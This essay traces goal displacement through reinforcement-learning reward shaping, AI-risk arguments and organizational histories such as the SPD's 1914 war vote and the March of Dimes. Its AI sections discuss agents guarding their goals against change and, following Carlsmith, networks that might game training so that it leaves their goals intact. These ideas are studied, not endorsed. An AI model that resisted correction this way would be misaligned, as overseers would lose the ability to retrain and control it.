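Designers reward progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent that receives nothing until it reaches a distant goal may take a very long time to find it. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used reward shaping to train an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

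The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a numerical example. An agent loses 1 point for every move and earns a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. Moving forward and then back therefore yields a net gain of 1, which the agent can repeat forever, while reaching the goal earns 100 only once.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, which can be anything. For each move, the agent receives a bonus equal to the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

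bonus = γ × potential(next state) − potential(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Bonuses of this form, called potential-based shaping, never change which behaviour is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best behaviour, unless the designer knows more about the world. In the bicycle problem, the rule subtracts 3 for every move in the wrong direction, so riding in circles earns nothing.

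The same rule fixes the three-state example. If there is no discounting, and the means has a potential of x and the other states a potential of 0, the agent gains x when it arrives at the means and loses x when it leaves. These cancel over a full round trip, so an agent that goes for the end still gets 19 every 102 steps. An agent that stays at the means gains x once and then gets only the true reward of −1 a step, so the best behaviour is the same for every x. Even if x were 1,000, an agent that stayed for a million steps would average −0.999 a step.

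This is worth checking directly because the undiscounted version of the theorem that Klassen presents assumes that the agent always reaches a final state eventually, and the three-state world never ends. The general reason is that the potentials cancel along any path, leaving only the last state's potential minus the first's. Averaged over a long enough time, that difference approaches zero.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that stays at the means loses 1% of the bonus x at every step. This loss is just enough to remove any advantage in giving the bonus back later.

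Value is an excellent potential, because the change in value after each move shows the agent whether things have got better or worse. In the worked case, the agent would receive 18.6 on arriving at the means and another 1.2 on reaching the end, and would lose 19.8 on returning to the common state. The faulty reward function of Theorem 2 uses the same numbers, but gives the 18.6 again at every step the agent stays at the means. So it does no harm to reward an agent according to how valuable a means is, as long as the agent can't collect the reward repeatedly for the same achievement.

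Results from actual training are more mixed. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot, and found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. It did make the results much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses, which is useful when the right size is unknown. Marklund and colleagues also describe work by Bradley Knox and others on a related reward that scores each action against the best available one. In theory, this reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but agents that learned from approximate versions of it did poorly.

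### Paying people by holdings or by progress

A group that pays its treasurer 1% of the fund every year is paying by holdings. Like the agent that collects x at every step, the treasurer does best if the group never spends the money. If the group pays for the year's growth instead, the treasurer earns nothing from a fund that merely sits there. But if the treasurer gets a bonus in good years and loses nothing in bad ones, the treasurer profits when the fund falls and rises again, which is the same flaw as in the bicycle's reward scheme.

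The safe version would penalize the treasurer whenever the fund shrinks, even when the group has spent the money on its purpose. This would be perverse if the contract did not also reward achieving that purpose. In the three-state world, the agent accepts losing x when it leaves the means because it can then receive 20 at the end. Potential-based bonuses preserve the incentives created by the agent's other rewards, but they can't supply a missing reward. If the end gave no reward, the agent would do best never to leave the common state, whatever potentials the designer chose.

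A group that hasn't settled its purpose has nothing to write in place of the 20. It could perhaps reward the treasurer for a well-run decision about what the money is for, but it would have to agree on what counts as one. It would also need to settle accounts with treasurers who leave while the fund is full, or they would keep a bonus they should have paid back later. Few people would sign such a contract. The analogy also leaves out a good deal, including that some treasurers already care about the purpose and would do the right thing on a flat salary.

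### When a limited learner should want the means

In the models so far, a reward for the means was either a mistake or something later taken back. Singh and colleagues argue that it can also be a designer's best choice. They separate an agent's reward from its fitness, which measures what the designer wants from the agent or what evolution selects for. They define the best reward function as the one that gives the agent the highest average fitness across the environments it might face. This function need not match the fitness function.

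In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it couldn't eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best reward based only on food penalized thirst. The useful penalties fell in a narrow range, and the best was small, at 0.04 on a scale where rewards ran from −1 to 1. Some agents with a much larger penalty drank enough but ate too little, a small example of goal displacement.

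Another of their experiments comes close to a deferred purpose. Food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life, so for the first 10,000 steps nothing it did could raise its fitness. The best of some 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes in itself. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and when food arrived they could start eating almost at once. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how to open a box. But here too, some reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open even more often, at the expense of eating.

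The largest difference came from a third world, in which worms appeared at the ends of three corridors and the agent couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's location. Singh and colleagues found that an agent with the best reward, which gave most weight to trying things the agent hadn't done recently, ate about 409 worms on average over 10,000 steps. An agent that moved at random ate about 60. An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one, because it got stuck expecting food where it had found food before.

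That agent needed a reward that changed what it was trying to do. Potential-based shaping couldn't have helped, because it leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and the agent couldn't work out what that behaviour was.

The argument for rewarding a means depends on the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used the same corridors but let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Extra rewards helped agents that could plan only a few steps ahead. Once an agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, a reward for worms alone worked as well as any other. Singh and colleagues cite a similar claim about evolution by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. They argue that a creature that fully understood the world would do best to want only descendants, but one that doesn't does better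 if it also wants food and sex.

People are limited too, so a coalition might well gather more power if its members enjoyed gathering it. But it is hard to get the amount of enjoyment right. The experimenters did so by running thousands of reward functions through complete lifetimes and counting the food, and evolution has had many lifetimes to work with. A coalition that defers its purpose has only one lifetime, and can't measure an equivalent result until the end of it.

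A reward for holding the means that suits a short-sighted agent may also be wrong for a patient one. In the three-state world, an agent for which each step counts 90% as much as the one before will leave the means for the end unless the reward for staying is more than about 2.2 per step. That threshold falls to about 0.4 at 99%, and to the original example's 0.2 for an agent with unlimited patience. The impatient agent takes the 20 because it is close, while the patient one also counts the long wait in the common state afterwards, so a much smaller reward is enough to keep it where it is.

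## Arguments over whether capable agents and patient groups keep their purposes

In the three-state world, the agent went wrong because its designer specified the wrong reward, not because its goal changed. Some of the best-known writing on AI risk argues that a capable agent that starts with the right goal would try to keep it. If so, goal displacement is a weakness of muddled reasoners like people, and better reasoners should be less prone to it.

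### Why a capable agent would guard its goals

The argument goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes tendencies he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates one of them, the tendency to preserve current goals, with an AI that loves books and can rewrite its own software. The AI refuses an edit that would make it want to burn books, because it judges the edit by its current goals and the edited AI would spend the rest of its existence working against them.

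Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this motive goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, and he expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. Such an agent would stop pursuing money as soon as money was no longer useful, and would resist any process that turned money into a final goal.

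A capable agent might reject good arguments for a new goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead, and decides by asking which goal would lead to more paperclips.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, and two of these matter for people who gather power. One arises because partners may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust. Bostrom suggests that such an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify this. Omohundro credits a similar idea to Carl Shulman, who pointed out that an agent could deter attacks by coming to value retribution even when it harms the agent itself. A coalition that needs allies could therefore have a good reason to deliberately turn a means into an end.

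The other exception concerns memory. Bostrom thinks an agent may discard part of its goals if that part would affect decisions too rarely to justify the resources needed to store it. He has computer memory in mind, but groups face a similar problem. A group has to teach its purpose to each new generation of members, and the details of that purpose affect hardly any decisions while the group is only gathering power.

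However, the argument applies to whatever goal an agent has at the moment. An agent that has already come to want money for its own sake has the same reason to protect that goal, and would resist anyone who tried to restore the old one.

How strongly an agent is motivated to protect a goal depends on what else it wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. Similarly, protecting one goal may set back the agent's other goals by more than the protected goal is worth to it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. This gives Omohundro some support, though a bias doesn't guarantee that an agent will preserve its desires.

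The argument fits organizations less well than single agents. Omohundro himself remarks that an agent made of many parts often behaves irrationally because its parts are each rational but in conflict. Similarly, Michels's party officials each protected their own goals competently, and in doing so undermined the party's goal.

### What keeps a means in its place

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, examine goals that are only a means to something else. Someone whose sole aim in life is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But if the oven melts while the same person is out buying cocoa powder for the cake, that is a serious problem. Buying the cocoa therefore has unstated limits, because it must not spoil anything else needed for the cake.

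More limits apply when the future is uncertain. A chef who wants a restaurant to succeed doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so while baking today's cake the chef avoids wasting ingredients or breaking tools that any future dish might need. The chef also leaves plates and counter space for the other chefs, whereas a chef who cared only about this cake might take them all.

The donations a fundraiser accepts can be a practical sign of displacement. A fundraiser who still treats money as a means will turn down a donation that would ruin the organization's reputation, because the organization will need that reputation later to serve its purpose. One who accepts it may have begun to want money for its own sake, or may have misjudged the risk.

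An agent with a modest goal may still gather a lot of resources. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could gather more resources to check its count again and again, as long as it had nothing better to do. It would look like a hoarder to an observer, even though its goal hadn't changed.

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether an agent needs a final goal. They imagine an AI that has only instrumental goals and tries not to get in the way of things that nearly everyone's plans require. They hope it would leave resources available to other people. A commenter on the post predicted that it would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and would learn to guard them from people who wanted some. The reply was that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other plans.

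A coalition that gathers flexible influence without a settled purpose is rather like this AI. The same commenter described two ways to keep a subgoal from doing damage. One is to check each step against the final goal, and the other is to allow only small, reversible steps. A coalition that hasn't settled its purpose can't check its steps against it, so it has to keep to small, reversible ones, which makes it hard to outgrow rivals.

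### Goals that change without anyone choosing

Omohundro's agent foresees a change to its goals and decides against it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes intrinsification, in which an agent's instrumental goal becomes one of its terminal goals without the agent ever considering whether to accept the change.

Their main example is money. Buying something we want produces a reward signal in the brain. Because we usually have money when this happens, the brain comes to associate the two, until getting money can set off the signal even if we buy nothing. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever led to reward, so they think the same could happen to an AI if some condition often accompanied its successes. Their account of how a deployed AI's goals could drift applies only if the AI keeps adapting to its surroundings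 after training, which they expect future systems to do.

An agent might hate the idea of its goals changing and still not prevent it, just as many gamblers never wanted to become gamblers. Omohundro argues that an agent has a motive to keep its goals, but the agent also needs to notice the change and be able to stop it.

Intrinsification requires the means and the reward to occur together repeatedly. If a coalition never spends money on its final purpose, its members never experience the two together. But they get praise and promotions whenever the fund grows, which is probably enough to make its growth feel good. Singh and colleagues noted that a learned signal normally fades once the real reward stops following it, but in a coalition the praise may continue for decades.

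In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a thought experiment about something very close to a deferred purpose. A trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts their brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist could protect their values by stacking as well as possible, so that the machine would have only their skill to correct. He thinks the altruist might learn to love fine brickwork and feel revulsion at a badly laid brick.

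His reason is that our goals may be mixed up with our habits, tastes and patterns of attention, in which case training that improves a skill will also change some of our values. He also imagines an animal rights activist who, under a similar machine, takes a job at a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Decades later the activist might no longer flinch at suffering nearby, and might even enjoy parts of the job, but still donate the money.

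Whether such a deal is worth taking depends on how much the agent's goals change. A paperclip maximizer that came to want blue paperclips would still make almost as many, since it would only have to spend some of its resources on paint. But if an altruist came out wanting to spend the billions on bricks, none of the money would serve its original purpose. Carlsmith isn't sure which to expect, and nobody can settle the question by argument alone.

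### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that an agent has to guard its goals to be rational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality because they want their conclusions to hold for agents with any goal.

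Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. She didn't fail to act on her goal on Monday, because nobody had offered her cake, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal. So she never failed to take the means required by a goal she had at the time.

Some philosophy of rationality supports the same conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses the view that rationality forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending that means. On this view, people can resolve the incoherence either by intending the means or by giving up the end.

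The most direct reply is that the mistake happens earlier, while the agent still has the goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses it. Keeping the goal is one of the means to the blue wall, and she has chosen not to take it. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality allows people to set themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail. Their critics respond that skipping the means is irrational whether or not a failure follows.

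A small calculation shows what they disagree about. An agent can make ten paperclips a day for two days, and on the first evening it can switch to wanting cakes. Let V₀ be how it values the world at the start, Vₜ how it will value the world on day t, and sₜ the state of the world on that day. There are at least two totals it could try to maximize:

- the sum of V₀(sₜ), which judges every day by its present goal
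- the sum of Vₜ(sₜ), which judges each day by the goal it has on that day

The agent keeps its goal under the first total, because keeping it yields 20 paperclips and switching yields 10. Under the second, it has no reason to keep wanting paperclips and would do best to switch to a goal it can't fail at, such as wanting the sun to rise.

Southan and colleagues claim that means-rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and they don't claim that AI systems will abandon theirs. Their claim seems right for an agent that cares about satisfying whatever goals it happens to have, but wrong for one that cares about something in the world, such as whether a wall is blue. Most people who gather power for a cause care about something in the world in that way.

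People who haven't chosen a cause are in more danger. If a coalition's only purpose is to get whatever its members turn out to want, it judges the future by the goals they will have then, as in the second total. If the members later want only a larger fund, the plan will have succeeded completely by that standard. To count this as a loss, they need to say in advance which changes of mind they would accept, such as those that follow an open debate about what is worth wanting. That gives them a purpose to protect, though a rather thin one.

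Omohundro expects a system to make its goals explicit early, because later versions of it will keep modifying themselves and can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. In Christiano's scenario, humans copy an AI's strategy before they know what they want, so they would have to skip this step.

### Which premises fit trained neural networks

An agent can guard a goal only if it can identify the goal, foresee a threat to it, and act on that threat. Omohundro pictured systems that examine and rewrite their own code. Today's neural networks are trained by a program that adjusts their millions or billions of numerical weights based on how well they perform. A network can affect these adjustments only through its behavior. Carlsmith considers whether a network could arrange its own workings so that any change to its goal would hurt its performance, which would lead training to leave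 the goal unchanged. He thinks this would be very hard for any system that isn't wildly superhuman.

The premise that an agent has a single clear goal also looks doubtful. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that real agents have many values that they must trade off against each other, and that an agent obsessed with a single goal would be confined to a very small niche. Carlsmith's point about goals mixed with habits was itself about networks. An agent like this might resist a large change to its values but allow many small ones.

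Intrinsification fits the training stage fairly well. If a network gets most of its rewards after passing tests or acquiring resources, training may teach it to want these things for their own sake, without any later change. Intrinsification fits less well after release, because most language models keep the same weights while people use them, so associations can't build up in the weights as they do in a brain. Experiments have shown that such a model can still stray from its assigned goal as text accumulates in its context. Systems that kept learning during use would meet the condition that Hendrycks and colleagues set.

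Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with noticing that a network's goal can drift even if the network tries hard to protect it. Suppose a network does whatever earns reward during training so that it can make paperclips afterwards. A network with the goal of making staples would behave in the same way, so training does not favour one goal over the other. Deferred purposes in general have this weakness, because success at gathering power does not keep any one purpose in place.

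### What rivals do to a group that spends

A coalition can keep its purpose and still end up with little influence. Suppose two coalitions start with equal holdings and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends 1% of its holdings each year on what it values, so it grows by 4%. The table shows the spender's share of their combined holdings if it spends 1% a year and if it spends only 0.1%.

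| Years | Share if it spends 1% a year | Share if it spends 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 49% |
| 100 | 28% | 48% |
| 200 | 13% | 45% |

Even at the higher rate of spending, the spender's holdings grow about 2,550-fold over 200 years. If it wants to feed the hungry, it can then feed far more of them than it could at the start. Its falling share matters if the two coalitions compete for something limited, such as votes or land, or if the richer one might attack.

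Nobody in this example changes their mind, yet after 200 years, 87% of the money belongs to people who have only ever used it for growth. Someone who studied only the richest coalition might conclude that wealth had corrupted it, but it wanted growth from the beginning. This is selection among groups, whereas goal displacement is a change of purpose within a group. Researchers can tell the two apart by following the same groups from the start. The remedies also differ, since better safeguards inside the spending coalition would not protect its share, but a treaty that limited everyone's growth might.

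*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, models an extreme case of selection among groups, in which civilizations colonize space. Nobody can travel faster than light, so the colonists who reach new territory first send out the next wave. After many waves, the colonists at the frontier are descended from those who put the most into moving on, whatever the first colonists valued. The title refers to the resources they use up in the race.

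The growth example supports Hanson on the direction of the effect, but the speed depends on how much a group's values cost. At 0.1% a year, two centuries of competition barely reduce the spender's share, and it would take about 2,000 years to bring it down to 13%. A cost this small is ruinous only if the competition lasts long enough, and Hanson is describing a very long competition.

### Whether patience is enough

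Carl Shulman replied to this kind of pessimism in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012). An altruist who cares about the whole future, and doesn't mind when the good happens, has as much reason to expand as someone who cares only about expansion, so the altruist can save just as much during the race and spend on happiness afterwards. In his example, a coalition that did this would still hold half of everything after 200 years, and its holdings would have grown about 17,300-fold.

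If this works, selection removes impatient altruists but not patient ones. That seems a good partial answer to Hanson, because competition acts on what groups do, and during the race the patient altruist does exactly what the pure expander does. But it requires that the race end, or at least slow down enough for spending to be safe, and that the altruist still be an altruist when that happens.

We can roughly estimate the cost of meeting the second condition. Suppose that holdings earn 5% a year, and that saving everything adds a 1% yearly risk of losing the purpose for good, compared with spending 1% a year and so keeping in practice. The saver's expected amount of money still serving the purpose then grows by 3.95% a year (1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395). The spender's grows by 4% a year, and the spender also does some good in the meantime.

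Leaving aside the good done along the way, the two plans break even when the added risk is about 0.95% a year. For a group that spends only 0.1% of its holdings, the break-even risk falls to about 0.095%. So if a little regular spending on the purpose does much to preserve it, that spending is probably worth the lost growth. These figures are based on the assumptions that a lost purpose never returns and that money without it is worth nothing, both of which may make saving look worse than it is. Money is also valued by its amount rather than by its share of the total, which favours spending.

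### When the contest isn't zero-sum

Shulman's patient altruist keeps up by copying what the expander does. Wei Dai objects that some moves can't be copied, because the contest isn't zero-sum. Wars and races can often end badly for both sides, and the side that minds this more is at a disadvantage.

He illustrates this with a game between two players, A and B, only one of whom can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. A values a victory by B at 2, but B values a victory by A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, press a button, or pass the button to B. Pressing it gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise causes the disaster. If A passes, B has the same options, with the 60% chance of winning now going to B if B presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

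B would press if given the button, since pressing is worth 1.8 (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so for A, passing is worth 1.2 (60% of 2), pressing 1.8, and surrendering 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without risk because B cares less about what happens if A wins.

In another of Wei Dai's models, two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one, which they divide in proportion to how much each burns to win it. In equilibrium, each burns half of its original holding and wins half of the new galaxy. Each ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy, whereas a peaceful split would have left each with a whole one. The altruist matches the rival exactly, as Shulman recommends, but the competition still destroys a quarter of the total resources.

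Critics doubted that real colonization would use up so many resources. They thought probes could travel at close to the speed of light using a tiny fraction of what was available, and that going slightly faster would bring little advantage. Wei Dai answered that rivals could send more ships instead of faster ones, and warships to escort them. This part of the dispute depends on physics and military technology that nobody understands well yet.

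In the button game, guarding its goals can also lead an agent to give up power. A could try to compete by becoming as ruthless as B, and would then press the button and win 60% of the time. But A has to judge that change by its current values, and by those a 60% chance of winning with a 40% chance of disaster is worth 1.8, less than the 2 from surrender. So if A protects its goals in the way Omohundro and Bostrom expect, it will surrender the power to keep its purpose.

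## Histories of organizations whose purpose was met, lost or kept

Unlike Player A in Wei Dai's game, people who run real organizations seldom know exactly how much a victory is worth or how bad a disaster would be, and sometimes they have only a few days to decide. Historians and sociologists have studied what some of them did when preserving the organization was no longer the same as serving its purpose.

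### The party that voted for a war

Socialists across Europe had argued for years that workers had no reason to kill each other for their employers' benefit. On 25 July 1914, the executive of the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) called on its members to protest against the approaching war. On 4 August, the party's deputies in the Reichstag, the German parliament, voted unanimously for the credits to pay for it.

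Michels had described the SPD as a party that valued its organization above its goals. By 1914 that organization was large, with about 1.1 million members, some 90 daily newspapers and 110 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag. Its allied trade unions had about 2.5 million members. Much of this had developed since 1890, when the laws against socialists lapsed.

Opposing the war credits would have put the party's organization at risk, because wartime law let army commanders close newspapers and ban meetings. The leaders sent Friedrich Ebert, one of the party's chairmen, and Otto Braun, its treasurer, to Zurich with the party's money so that they could carry on from abroad if the party was banned. The unions promised not to strike during the war. Michels added a chapter to the 1915 English edition of his book that presented the vote for the credits as confirmation of his theory. He thought the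 party had given up its internationalism to save itself.

But the deputies had other reasons to vote as they did. Many believed that Germany was defending itself against Russia, whose tsar they regarded as the worst enemy of socialism in Europe. Many of their voters believed it too, and were about to become soldiers. A vote against the credits wouldn't have stopped the war, since the other parties held 287 seats. Someone who was sincerely saving the SPD's strength for a better moment might have refused to risk everything the party had built for a gesture.

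When the deputies met privately on 3 August, 78 were for the credits and 14 against. Party discipline required the 14 to vote with the majority, and one of them, Hugo Haase, read out the party's statement in favour. Haase's conduct fits Merton's theory better than Michels's, because he put a rule about unity ahead of a purpose he still believed in.

If the SPD voted for war credits out of fear for its large organization, socialist parties with less to lose should have been more willing to oppose the war. Serbia's two socialist deputies did oppose their government's war credits, although Austria-Hungary had attacked their country, and Russia's socialist deputies refused to vote for theirs. Neither group had much of an organization to protect. But the French socialists, who had fewer than 100,000 members, supported their government as readily as the Germans did. The size of the organization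 may have mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation.

The vote also failed to keep the organization intact. The SPD's membership fell to about 243,000 by 1917, though largely because the army had conscripted so many members. In December 1915, Haase and a group of other deputies voted against new credits, and in April 1917 the opposition founded a separate party. The new party had 120,000 members by January 1918 and 750,000 by the spring of 1920. Some people had clearly remembered the old purpose, as Gouldner would have predicted, but they had to leave the SPD to pursue it, and the old executive kept the party's central newspaper.

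The majority party eventually used the power it had preserved. It led Germany's government after the revolution of 1918 and introduced the eight-hour working day, which socialists had demanded for decades. It also used soldiers against the radical left. Whether the party had lost its purpose in 1914 depends partly on which purpose one means, since it had failed completely to stop the war but could claim that its caution had helped it improve workers' lives.

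### The pension movement that began selling goods

In 1933, Francis Townsend, a California doctor, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to every American over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within the month. He expected the spending to end the Depression. By 1936, his organization claimed about two million members.

Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935. It gave retired workers a pension, but a much smaller one than Townsend wanted. The first monthly cheque, in 1940, was for $22.54. The law met the movement's purpose only in part, and the organization kept campaigning. In 1939, the House of Representatives rejected a version of Townsend's plan by 302 votes to 97.

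Prosperity harmed the movement more than that defeat did. Banton and Sills's encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* lists the end of the Depression and the spread of private pensions as the changes the movement had to cope with. It no longer recruited effectively, and its membership fell sharply, to well under 100,000 by the early 1950s. The remaining clubs offered recreation to old people, and the organization supported itself through retail sales. The sociologist Sheldon Messinger, who studied this decline in 1955, observed that the organized arms of a movement may stay intact long after the movement has lost momentum.

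This looks more like goal displacement than any of the other cases here. A national pension remained the official aim, but people spent their time on activities that kept the organization going, such as entertaining members and selling them things. A defender could reply that the sales would have kept the clubs alive in case a later depression made the plan popular again. Judging that reply would require knowing how much of the sales revenue went into campaigning.

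The organization's loss of purpose did little damage outside it, because its influence consisted almost entirely of its members, who could leave. But if a coalition has stored its influence as money, people who have forgotten the purpose still control all of it.

Organizations tend to keep property and staff longer than members. Banton and Sills describe a study by John Tsouderos, who followed ten voluntary associations over time and found that they grew and then became increasingly formal. Membership started to fall when this second period began, and income fell midway through it, but spending, property and the number of administrative employees rose slowly throughout. Ten associations are too few to establish a general pattern, but judging by these figures, an association's assets are a poor guide to whether people still support it.

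### The charity whose disease disappeared

Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had paralysed from the waist down in 1921, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. It raised money through small donations and spent it on research and patient care. The comedian Eddie Cantor named its fundraising campaign the March of Dimes. The sums became large, and *Show Dimes Goal*, a newspaper item from the 1950s, reports a drive for $64 million.

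The foundation funded Jonas Salk's vaccine and a trial that, according to National Geographic, involved more than 1.8 million children. On 12 April 1955, the head of the trial declared the vaccine safe and effective, and vaccinations started within days.

The vaccine gave the foundation something close to a natural devaluation test. Within a few years it made raising money against polio nearly pointless, and anyone could see what the foundation did next. The test was imperfect because patients who were already paralysed still needed care and millions of children still needed vaccinating. But few organizations have come so close to achieving their goal.

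The foundation went on raising money and took on birth defects in 1958. Banton and Sills report that by 1967 it was still a successful health charity, concentrating on birth defects. It changed its name to the March of Dimes in 1979, according to its own published history. Infection Control Today's *Polio Victory Remembered on 50th Anniversary of Salk Vaccine Field Trials* describes a later $75 million campaign against premature birth.

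It seems wrong to class the foundation as a hoarder, as a strict reading of the devaluation test would, just because its behaviour continued after its original end had gone. The foundation said openly what its new goal was and spent its money on it. Volunteers and donors who cared only about polio could stop giving, and the foundation would have noticed because it depended on fresh donations every year. So the test needs a second step. When a group carries on after its purpose has gone, we also have to ask what it now uses its resources for and whether it has told the people who supplied them. The Townsend organization does badly on this second step, while the foundation does fairly well.

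David Sills, who wrote the sociological half of the encyclopedia article, studied the foundation shortly before polio ceased to be a threat. In *The Volunteers* (1957) he predicted that it would adapt, arguing that its volunteers had already made it "something other than a special purpose association". The forecast deserves more weight than most claims in case studies because he published it before he could know the outcome.

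Goal succession can still serve an organization's self-interest. The sociologist Peter Blau, who named the process in 1955, argued that an organization that reaches its goals has to find new ones to keep its members motivated and justify its existence. Michels complained of the same instinct for self-preservation, but here it led to research on birth defects. The American Red Cross may be a clearer example. After the world wars, its structure and finances were too large for disaster relief alone, so it looked for new purposes to justify them and added public health work and a blood donor programme.

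Whether that matters depends on whose purpose one wants to protect. A donor who gave a dime to help sick children would probably have approved of the research on birth defects. One who wanted polio wiped out everywhere might have preferred the foundation to take the vaccine abroad, where the disease kept paralysing children for decades.

Sills compares four organizations that had to adjust to a changed world, and his labels describe how well they survived rather than whether they kept their purpose. He calls the Red Cross and the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) successful. The YMCA began by trying to improve young men's spiritual condition, among other things, and ended up with more athletics, less evangelism and a much broader membership. He calls the Woman's Christian Temperance Union unsuccessful. It kept condemning alcohol while middle-class Americans grew more relaxed about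 drinking, and it lost its middle-class members. But the temperance union perhaps did better than the YMCA at keeping its purpose.

A coalition with a deferred purpose could abuse the idea of succession. The polio foundation could show that the disease it fought had gone, but such a coalition has no old goal that it must publicly give up, so it can present whatever it does later as the purpose it was always going to choose.

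### The union whose leaders could lose

The International Typographical Union, which organized the people who set type for newspapers and other printers, had about 100,000 members in the early 1950s. Its two political parties competed in free elections for the top posts, and members regularly voted leaders out. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman tried to explain how the union had escaped the oligarchy that Michels expected. AcaWiki's summary of the book describes it as an extended rebuttal of Michels.

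The printers' work was part of the explanation. Many worked nights, when their neighbours were asleep, so they made friends with each other and formed clubs and sports leagues that the union's leadership didn't run. There a printer could learn how to chair a meeting and hear complaints about the union's officers that its official journal might not print.

The union's structure also helped. Strong local branches had existed before the national union, and they kept enough independence for an opposition to develop within them. Members elected the national officers directly and settled many important questions by referendum. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1988), Lipset stressed that the study had specified the social surroundings of each unit, which let the three researchers show that people with similar personal traits behave differently in different environments. On this account,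 printers weren't unusually democratic people and might have put up with an oligarchy in another union.

An officer who lost an election could also go back to the print shop without the ruin that Michels's officials feared, because typesetting was skilled and respected work and the union's officials earned little more than its members.

The two parties show that the members kept control of the union, and it also seems to have kept its purpose. It was willing to use its strength, as when its Chicago newspaper printers stayed on strike for 22 months from November 1947. It also defended some odd practices, such as printers at many newspapers insisting on being paid to set type for advertisements that had arrived ready to print. The newspapers then threw the new type away. This wasted time, but it protected printers' jobs, which the union existed to do. But the union couldn't save the craft from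 computers, and by 1987 it had merged into the Communications Workers of America.

Democracy of this kind would protect a deferred purpose less well, because elections make leaders serve what the members want now. Printers voted on their own wages and hours, so their wishes rarely conflicted with the union's purpose. Members of a coalition that is gathering money to benefit strangers, or people not yet born, might vote to spend it on themselves.

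The sociologist Reinhard Bendix, whom Banton and Sills quote, argued that a minority can impose its own idea of success only as long as the members disagree about what success means. Printers could judge success by whether their pay had gone up. A coalition that hasn't settled its purpose has put off the agreement that, according to Bendix, would let its members control their leaders.

Lipset didn't expect many unions to copy the printers. He concluded that most unions can't meet the requirements of democracy most of the time. But he thought that even a dictatorial union protects its workers' economic interests better than no union at all, as long as neither the state nor the employer controls it. If he was right, a union can keep serving its purpose after its members have lost control of it.

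### The foundation that set a closing date

Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, set up the Atlantic Foundation in Bermuda in March 1982 with $5 million. In November 1984 he gave it his entire 38.75% share of the business. When the foundation sold those shares in October 1996, its endowment reached $3.5 billion. *Winding Down the Atlantic Philanthropies* (Proscio, 2010) describes how the foundation went about spending the money, using its own records and dozens of anonymous interviews. The foundation paid for the research, so the account calls for some caution, though it reports plenty of muddle and disagreement.

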